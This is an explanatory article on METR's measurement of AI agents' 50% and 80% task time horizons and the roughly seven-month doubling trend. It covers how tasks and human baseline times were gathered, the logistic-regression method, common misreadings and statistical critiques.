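# The seven-month doubling estimate for AI agent time horizons, 2019 to 2025

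## What the seven-month figure says

In March 2025 the research nonprofit METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take about an hour. METR tested 13 models from those six years, plotted each one's task length on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and calculated the doubling time from the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

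METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California, and has about 30 staff. It split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large AI companies give it computing credits but no cash, according to a New York Times column that The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the full account of the study in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They later published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The added word "Software" is useful because nearly all the evidence concerns software and closely related work. The March 2025 version, whose newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, puts the doubling time at 212 days. The current version adds OpenAI's o3 and puts it at 207 days. Both round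 to seven months. Figures from both versions appear below, each labelled with its version.

### Agents, scaffolds and time horizons

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it has to run commands, read the results and try again, so evaluators connect it to a program called a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results, and trims the growing record to fit the amount of text the model can take in. A model with its scaffold is called an agent. Kwa and colleagues gave most of their models the same basic scaffold, with access to Python and Bash (the standard command-line language on Linux) but no task-specific help.

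METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then has the AI agent attempt the same tasks. Agents fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. METR's announcement of 19 March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (also the paper's original title), reported that the models of the day succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that take humans less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The human time at which a curve through the results crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, or simply its time horizon. The stricter 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%. The March 2025 version of the paper gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes (the abstract has "around 50 minutes") and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

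The doubling time is the number of days in which the horizon of the leading models doubles along the fitted line.

To give a sense of scale, the right-hand column of the table paraphrases how Kwa and colleagues, in the March 2025 version of their paper, describe METR tasks of roughly the length in each row.

| Human time | Example task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | Knowledge a programmer needs, with no action to take |
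| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | Comparable to a component of paid work |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | About the easiest meaningful step in a real software project |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from example files | About the shortest job that could stand alone as a paid project |
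| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run some 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor | A software project of real value |

As the horizon grows from three seconds to one hour, a model goes from recognising the right file to producing a small piece of finished software, succeeding at least half the time in each case.

### What a seven-month doubling amounts to

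At the March 2025 estimate of one doubling every 212 days, a horizon of H grows to H × 2^(d/212) after d days, which is a factor of about 3.3 per year. Ten doublings take 2,120 days, a little under six years, and multiply the horizon by 1,024, which would turn two seconds into about 34 minutes. The measured increase from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat steeper, closer to eleven doublings, and Kwa and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies above the long-run trend line.

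The seven-month figure attracted attention because of what it implies for the next few years. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to a full working day in three doublings, or about 21 months. Reaching a month of full-time work, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years. The March 2025 version of the paper projects a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. That projection assumes that the growth rate holds, and the paper's forecast about automating month-long software work also depends on the results carrying over to real software tasks.

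Because growth is exponential, errors in the measured level of the horizons also change the forecast dates fairly little. Suppose METR's tasks overstate every model's horizon tenfold, so that a true horizon of six minutes is measured as an hour. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 700 days, which is why METR says a tenfold error moves the arrival dates by only around two years. This holds only if the error is about the same for early and late models. If the tasks overstate the horizons of newer models more, the estimated growth rate is also wrong, and the two-year figure doesn't apply.

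METR was less certain of the rate than the seven-month headline figure implies. In its announcement, METR called the overall trend "roughly correct, at around 1-4 doublings per year", which means the horizon grows between twofold and sixteenfold each year. A seven-month doubling time is about 1.7 doublings a year.

Equal multiples of human time are also not necessarily equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A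 constant doubling time describes a steady rise in the human length of the tasks, but it is less informative about how much harder the tasks became for the models at each stage.

### Why METR measured length

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and by 2025 AI models were reaching near-top scores on new benchmarks faster and faster. Once the leading models all score near the top, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. The gap between GPT-2 and o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, can't be measured by comparing percentages from tests that never suited both. Designers add to the problem when they choose questions because current models fail at them, which biases any comparison with people. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers removed questions that the best models of the time could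 answer.

Human time is a unit that applies at all these levels. A benchmark that uses it can still saturate, so people have to write longer tasks as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The project also tried to explain why models that beat experts on exam-style questions could not, in METR's judgment, reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's explanation was that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If so, agents should fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and they do. But this correlation doesn't establish the cause, because those tasks may also require rarer skills.

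Safety was also a motive. Many AI developers have committed to choosing precautions based on what their models can do, which requires measurements that keep working as capabilities grow.

The idea of ranking AI by the duration of tasks predates METR's data. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra developed the "bio-anchors" framework to forecast advanced AI from the amount of computation needed to train it. In part of that framework, training took much more computation when the tasks an AI would need to perform to transform the economy had a longer "effective horizon length".

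In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo brought the idea closer to its present form by proposing a sliding scale in place of the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do them. A one-second AGI would answer trivia and recognise objects; a one-hour AGI would sit exams and handle most tasks in white-collar jobs; a one-month AGI would found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs.

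A one-hour time horizon falls far short of one-hour AGI because METR's measure is much narrower than Ngo's standard. Ngo's standard requires a machine to outperform experts at most cognitive work, whereas a time horizon covers a particular set of tasks that an agent only has to complete half the time.

The discussion under Ngo's post anticipated two later disputes. Asked for a rate, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. Another participant expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. A third questioned whether duration is the right measure at all. He argued that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but that AI could soon do the first, while the second might need new algorithms. Ngo accepted that AI would not master all one-month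 tasks at the same time, and predicted only that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. METR's data can test that prediction for METR's own tasks, but not for work like the laser sensor research.

### How people misread it

Investors and AI companies follow the chart closely. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes that judgment in *Against the METR graph* and disputes it, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of humans is small and biased.

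According to METR's reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is in units of human time, not how long an AI can work unattended. That misreading is the most common one, and it appears even in the New York Times column, which describes METR's procedure in some detail but presents the aim as finding out how long agents could work "before getting stuck". Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent that completes a one-hour task in ten minutes therefore gets credit for an hour, while one that runs all day and fails gets none. METR also considers a thousand one-hour maths problems a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

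A one-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, so it is also a misreading to conclude that it can do every task of up to an hour. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user therefore could not assume even odds on any particular task in that range, and the column goes too far in saying that agents complete tasks of this length "reliably". Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a note that METR (2026) published in January that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that a 50%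 horizon can't show at what task length an AI reaches that rate.

The estimate also doesn't cover every kind of task, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa wrote that when METR applied the method to other subjects, time horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly.

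The seven-month figure is sometimes misreported. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. METR's long-run estimate in 2025 was seven months. Rates near four months come from fits to newer models, which have improved faster since 2024.

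Finally, METR measures task length by the time taken by skilled people who have little knowledge of the code or organisation behind each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who has worked on the same project for years might need far less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

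## How the tasks were chosen and human times measured

METR drew its 170 tasks from three suites, which differ in task length, type of work and how METR determined the human times. Both versions of the paper use the same tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Where the human time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff, timed on every task |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Contractors, timed on 76 tasks; researchers' estimates for 21 |
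| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | A fixed rating |

Kwa and colleagues report 169 tasks, 148 of them with human times, but the rows of their table add up to 170 and 149.

### HCAST and RE-Bench

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) provides most of the evidence about models released since 2023. Its tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and range from looking up a fact to fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Each task has written instructions, some starting files, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Most involve no images, because current models are better with text, and an agent can solve all of them by editing text through a command line. Kwa and colleagues expect that people with a few years' experience in the relevant field could do most of the tasks, and the designers did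 not try to make them as hard as possible.

The 97 tasks fall into 46 families. For example, the tasks in one family are to make crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make a small crossword has a better than average chance of making a larger one, so ten crossword tasks provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight.

RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. In one, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In another, it has to recover as much performance as it can from a partly scrambled language model. All seven are rated at eight hours, so they measure how models do only at that length. Models released before 2025 rarely passed them. The best of those models, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a success rate of 11%.

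METR had people complete every task at least once to check that it was possible. It also chose self-contained tasks, which require much less background knowledge than a typical task within a larger project.

METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that some selection bias may remain. It says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. This is a milder form of the filtering that Kwa and colleagues criticise in HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam.

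Published solutions could inflate the models' results, because a model that saw a task's solution during training may reproduce it without having the skill the task is meant to test. Witkin points out that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in METR's study. Eleven of those consist of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks are public but the solutions aren't. These counts of families don't give the exact share of affected tasks or measure how much any model memorised. The risk is greater for newer models, because a model can't have trained on a solution published after its training ended, so memorisation would tend to make progress look faster than it was. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to limit the problem.

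### Why METR wrote SWAA

METR's first attempts to estimate a trend used only HCAST and RE-Bench, and only models from 2023 onwards, and the results were very uncertain. Extending the trend in one early graph by just 12 months gave a 95% interval for the time horizon of 30 minutes to two years, according to a reply by one of the paper's authors to the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

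Including older models gives a longer timeline and so a better estimate of the growth rate. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person longer than a minute, and the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute. If a model fails every task, METR can tell only that its horizon is shorter than the shortest task. METR therefore wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of tasks that take people a few seconds.

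SWAA consists of single steps that programmers perform as part of longer work. Three of its five task families are multiple-choice questions about which file has a certain property, which team should investigate an alert, and what to do with an incoming request. For example, one task is to pick, from a list of four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. The tasks in the other two families are to fill in a missing word of code and to solve a simple arithmetic problem.

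The researchers created the SWAA questions without seeing how any model performed on them. If they had seen results, they might have kept questions that produced a neat progression from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They drafted 71 questions, then dropped the five that more than one human had failed. They developed the prompt for the models on a separate set of questions. These precautions don't remove every possible bias. One of the researchers disclosed that Claude wrote many of the SWAA questions, and a language model may write in a style that suits other language models.

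The success rates below, from Kwa and colleagues' current version, show how the suites divide up the models.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assigned) | 0% (assigned) |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | not reported | 65% | 40% |

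Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds, while HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes, so the suites have few tasks in between. Kwa and colleagues say that this limits their ability to measure horizons in that range. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, which passes nearly every SWAA task and almost no HCAST task. Its horizon must lie somewhere near the gap, but there are too few tasks there to locate it more precisely.

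The suites also contain different kinds of task. A SWAA task is a single question, whereas an HCAST task requires an agent to run commands and react to the results. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two. Across all the tasks, human time predicts the models' average success rate well, with an R² of about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit is weaker within each suite, where the LessWrong user chelsea 1 calculated an R² of 0.48 for HCAST, 0.27 for SWAA and 0.01 for RE-Bench. Some weakening is expected, since each suite covers a narrower range of lengths and the RE-Bench tasks hardly differ in length at all. But some of the strong overall relationship seems to come from the contrast between suites.

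### Timing the humans

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. The study uses over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Of the baselines, 249 are SWAA attempts that lasted seconds, and the other 558 are HCAST and RE-Bench attempts that averaged about four and a half hours each. One author put the cost of baselining at over $150,000.

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing the HCAST paper, reports that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and that 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

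HCAST baseliners worked on the same software platform as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They aimed for a target score on each task. METR discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and used only successful attempts to set the task's length. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, or 62%. The rate would be 51% if calculated from the total of 558 attempts for HCAST and RE-Bench.

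METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Human times on the same task usually include a few very long ones, which raise the ordinary average more than the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts the models' success better.

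Most tasks have few human times to average. Witkin estimates about three successful baselines per task, but this is an average over all 97 HCAST tasks, including the 21 with no usable successes. The average is between three and four for the tasks that people completed under test conditions.

METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no successful baseline, using the time people had taken while checking each task under looser conditions and the lengths of similar tasks. The HCAST contributor distrusts these estimates, and his own task illustrates the problem. METR's data list its easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10. The main evidence was the number of hours reported by a playtester he had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. He is confident that they reported honestly, but objects to the incentive. When he refitted the trend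 without the estimated tasks, it hardly changed.

Estimated human times have since become more important. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14 in the original suite. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026), so the horizons of the newest models depend heavily on estimates.

For RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could. Their times therefore don't reflect differences in difficulty, so METR rates every task at eight hours. Their average score became the pass mark for the AI agents. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the pass mark harder to reach.

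METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which is too much error for a two-second task. Its employees therefore did the SWAA baselines in a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Each multiple-choice task had four baselines and allowed only one answer, to prevent guessing. Each fill-in task had three, and people could keep trying until they were right or chose to skip it.

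Human times for SWAA and HCAST tasks measure slightly different things, because an HCAST time includes the minutes a contractor spent reading the instructions. A SWAA time covers one question, answered by a METR employee who already knew the instructions.

### How the human times may be wrong

A model that completes a task gets too much credit if the task's rated length is too long, and too little if it is too short. Some of the known biases make the ratings too long and others make them too short.

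Counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the most time tend to give up or run out of time, and their times are left out of the mean. Often, fewer than half of the attempts on longer tasks succeeded. Baseliners mostly had to stop at about eight hours, so in the HCAST contributor's hypothetical example, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours, as long as both had some successes. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their ratings for longer tasks are too low, so they may be underestimating how fast models improve.

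METR left out the failures for two reasons. Using them properly would have required many more attempts, enough to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent. Many of the failures also seemed to be poor evidence of difficulty. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others quit for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

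Overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular network connection.

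Together, these two biases would make the ratings too long for short HCAST tasks and too short for long ones. Progress from ten-minute to eight-hour tasks would then look smaller than it was, and the true doubling time over that range would be shorter than the measured one.

Witkin argues that the long times are inflated as well. Baseliners came to each task without background knowledge, and some tasks were only loosely related to their expertise. He expects that specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on very short ones, which would make the measured growth too fast. METR partly agrees, saying on its reference page that the human times probably overstate how long an expert would take. In a small METR test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

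Witkin also objects to paying baseliners by the hour, since slower work earns more. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Baseliners who succeeded received half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest received their full hourly rate times that average. If the average is four hours and the rate is $75, taking five hours instead of four earns an extra $75 but may forfeit the $300 speed bonus. Whether slowing down pays depends on how likely the baseliner is to be fastest and whether there is another task to move on to. Witkin thinks the speed bonus was too unlikely to matter for most people, but Kwa and colleagues think the scheme made people hurry and quit. Neither side has tested a different payment scheme, so it remains uncertain whether this one slowed people down or hurried them.

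Another result suggests that the human data are poor for long tasks. METR calculated a time horizon for the baseliners using the same method as for the models. The result was around 1.5 hours, although one would expect about eight because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged failures. Taken at face value, it would mean that o3, whose horizon is about 110 minutes in the current version of the paper, had already overtaken the baseliners.

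The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these imperfect data are still useful. People, like AI models, succeed less often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate becomes a stricter standard for AI relative to people as tasks get longer. The post proposes comparing models with the baseliners' own success rate at each length, and estimates that models would reach human level on this measure in roughly 2026 or 2027. The argument is reasonable, but the date depends directly on failure rates that METR believes its own incentives distorted.

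### How METR ran the AI agents

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, because the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. This came to about 1,360 runs for an agent that attempted every task, though the number varies slightly because a few runs failed due to problems with METR's computers. METR (2026) still described eight attempts as typical in March 2026.

Most models used the same scaffold, modular-public, which runs the model's commands one at a time until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 and its early release, o1-preview, seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so METR gave them different scaffolds. At each step in o1's scaffold, triframe, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each command twice on a scale from −2 to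 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR developed these scaffolds on separate practice tasks. For SWAA, which doesn't require running anything, it used a simple prompt.

A better scaffold can raise a model's score considerably. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on scaffolds for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat their results as a reasonable lower bound. They also note that the scaffolds used little computing power. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost at about $144 an hour, so METR could have spent more on each task, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best. The extra effort on some newer models could also make the trend slightly steeper, but Kwa and colleagues did not measure this effect.

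METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with partial scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On HCAST this is the target score the baseliners aimed for, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of the pass mark gets no credit, which matters most on RE-Bench, where agents often made partial progress.

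GPT-2's context window is too small for the scaffold, so METR never ran it on HCAST or RE-Bench and assigned it a score of zero on all those tasks. This is a safe assumption, because the much more capable GPT-3 stand-in also scored zero on them, and Kwa and colleagues found that leaving out the zeros made a negligible difference.

OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 through its API, so METR tested the closest models still available, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and plotted their results at the originals' release dates. OpenAI advertises these substitutes as equivalent in performance, but METR can't check whether they perform equally on its tasks. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early time horizons are too long and the measured growth is too slow.

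## How a model's successes and failures become a time horizon

After the runs, METR has a human time for each task and a record of how often each agent passed it. It calculates each agent's time horizon from this data using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a measured quantity. The regression predicts whether the agent passes a task from the logarithm of the task's human time.

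### The curve

Kwa and colleagues fit the following formula to each agent separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the predicted probability that the agent passes a task, and t is the task's human time. The regression chooses h and β for each agent so that the predictions match that agent's results as closely as possible. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, values near 0 for large negative numbers, and values near 1 for large positive numbers.

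The 50% time horizon is h because a task whose human time t equals h makes log h − log t zero, which gives a p of 0.5 whatever the value of β. The difference is positive on shorter tasks, so p is above 0.5, and negative on longer tasks, so p is below 0.5.

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula implies that the odds of success, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, are (h/t)^β. Doubling a task's length therefore halves the odds if β is 1 and quarters them if β is 2. With a larger β, the agent goes from passing nearly everything to failing nearly everything over a narrower range of lengths. The figures below use natural logarithms. The value of β depends on the base, so in base 2 a β of 1 would become about 0.7 for the same curve.

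Each task in a family of n is weighted by 1/√n, so tasks from larger families count less. A family of nine, for example, counts as three tasks in total. This is a compromise between counting all nine in full, which would let one type of puzzle dominate, and counting the family as a single task, which would waste most of its data.

The fit also includes regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values. Without it, β can grow indefinitely when an agent passes every task below some length and fails every task above it, because a steeper curve then always fits better. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend hardly changed when they varied the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 0.2, but the penalty became a source of error in METR's figures for later models.

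### The link to exam scoring

The formula is adapted from item response theory, a set of methods for scoring tests. In a common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is σ(β(η − α)), where η is the person's ability, α is the question's difficulty, and β is the question's slope, which describes how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from the answers, so a question counts as hard if able people get it wrong.

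METR replaces the estimated difficulty α with log t, which it knows from the human baselines. This puts ability on the same scale, as log h, so the horizon h is in minutes. METR also uses one slope per agent instead of one per task. Kwa and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer parameters to estimate, since they have far more tasks than agents. An agent's horizon also doesn't depend on which other agents METR tested.

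The formula's disadvantage is that it treats any two tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard for an agent. Item response theory can detect differences between such tasks because it estimates difficulty from agents' results. Fithian's re-estimation relaxed METR's assumption in this way.

METR also assumes that an agent can't pass by guessing, but a random answer to one of SWAA's multiple-choice questions is right a quarter of the time. Kwa and colleagues say that the assumption affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. Still, GPT-2 passed only 40% of SWAA, so lucky guesses could account for a noticeable part of its score.

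### A worked example

In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two values determine its whole curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (59/15)^β must equal 4. Since 59/15 is about 3.93, β is ln 4 / ln 3.93, or about 1.0.

The same formula gives a predicted chance of success for any other task length. For a four-hour task, the odds are 59/240, or about 0.25, which corresponds to a 20% chance of success. For an eight-hour task the chance is about 11%, and for a one-minute task it is about 98%.

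Averaged over many tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon fails one in five 15-minute tasks and passes one in five four-hour tasks.

### How well human time predicts success

The R² between human time and the models' average success is about 0.83 (the current version of the paper has 0.80 in its text and 0.83 in its figure). This R² doesn't measure how well the logistic curve fits any one agent, and one agent's results are noisier than an average over many.

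In the March 2025 version, Kwa and colleagues compare how well human time predicts models' success with how well models' results predict one another. The models' average success has a correlation of 0.91 with log human time, while the results of two models have an average correlation of 0.73. Human time thus seems to predict whether a model will pass a task better than another model's result does. But the comparison favours human time, because averaging over models removes much of the noise from the success rates used in the first correlation.

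Some tasks are also harder for AI than the time they take humans would suggest, and they tend to be harder for all the models. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task was above or below what the task's length predicted, and found that these deviations had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. The horizons of different models therefore share much of their error. For example, a suite that happened to contain unusually easy tasks would raise all the horizons together.

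A smooth curve also can't fit the jump in success between SWAA and HCAST. This matters little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons, which are both well inside HCAST's range, but more for stricter thresholds. Its 98% horizon on the same curve would be just over a minute, near the bottom of that range.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve also gives the horizon at any other success threshold. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a smaller fraction when β is lower. In the current version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies that β is between about 0.8 and 1.0.

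The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate:

| Version | Doubling time, 50% horizon | Doubling time, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 212 days | 213 days |
| Current | 207 days | 204 days |

The doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons differ by well under the margin of error, so the seven-month figure doesn't depend on which of the two thresholds METR chose. This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because each model's two horizons come from the same curve, fitted to the same runs. If the slope β were identical for every model, the two doubling times would have to match exactly. Their near-match shows that β had no strong trend over the six years. If newer models had become much more consistent on tasks well within their reach, β would have risen and the 80% horizon would have grown faster than the 50% one.

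A constant ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also means a constant delay between them. A factor of four is two doublings, or about 14 months, and a factor of six is about 18 months. If the trend holds, the leading model a little over a year from now will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of the length that today's leading model handles half the time.

### Why success falls with length

The logistic curve describes how success declines with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Radioactive atoms have a fixed half-life because their hazard rate is constant, and on Ord's account an agent's 50%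 horizon is its half-life.

This pattern might arise if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success.

Ord's account describes each agent with only one number, so it predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the prediction is 19 minutes, against METR's estimate of about 15, and Ord considers the difference within the noise. A constant hazard also explains why horizons at different success rates double at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles all of them.

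Ord drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as the logistic ones, better for some agents and worse for others. He did no formal test and said that someone should. The two curves nearly agree on short tasks and diverge on long ones, as these predictions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show:

| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
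| 4 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual success rate on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks was 4%, between the two predictions. At METR's usual eight attempts per task, that is about two passes in 56 attempts, which is too few to decide between the curves.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was responding to Hamilton (2026), who had fitted the Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, κ. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Large, long-lived mammals have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells, and Hamilton asked whether larger models would also become less error-prone over long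 tasks. He found κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The models' lower κ also fits METR's 80% horizons better than a κ of 1. With κ in that range, the 80% horizons should be 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, and the measured ratios are 4 to 6.

A falling hazard would suggest that agents get into a rhythm or recover from early mistakes, but the same curve can arise when an agent's hazard stays constant on every task. Suppose half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of three hours. At one hour, the agent passes 12.5% of the hard tasks and 79% of the easy ones, or 46% overall. At two hours it passes 32% overall, whereas a constant overall hazard would give 21%, the square of 46%. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.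 Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, or from tasks on which the hazard rises. METR's 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizons, so Hamilton's result doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

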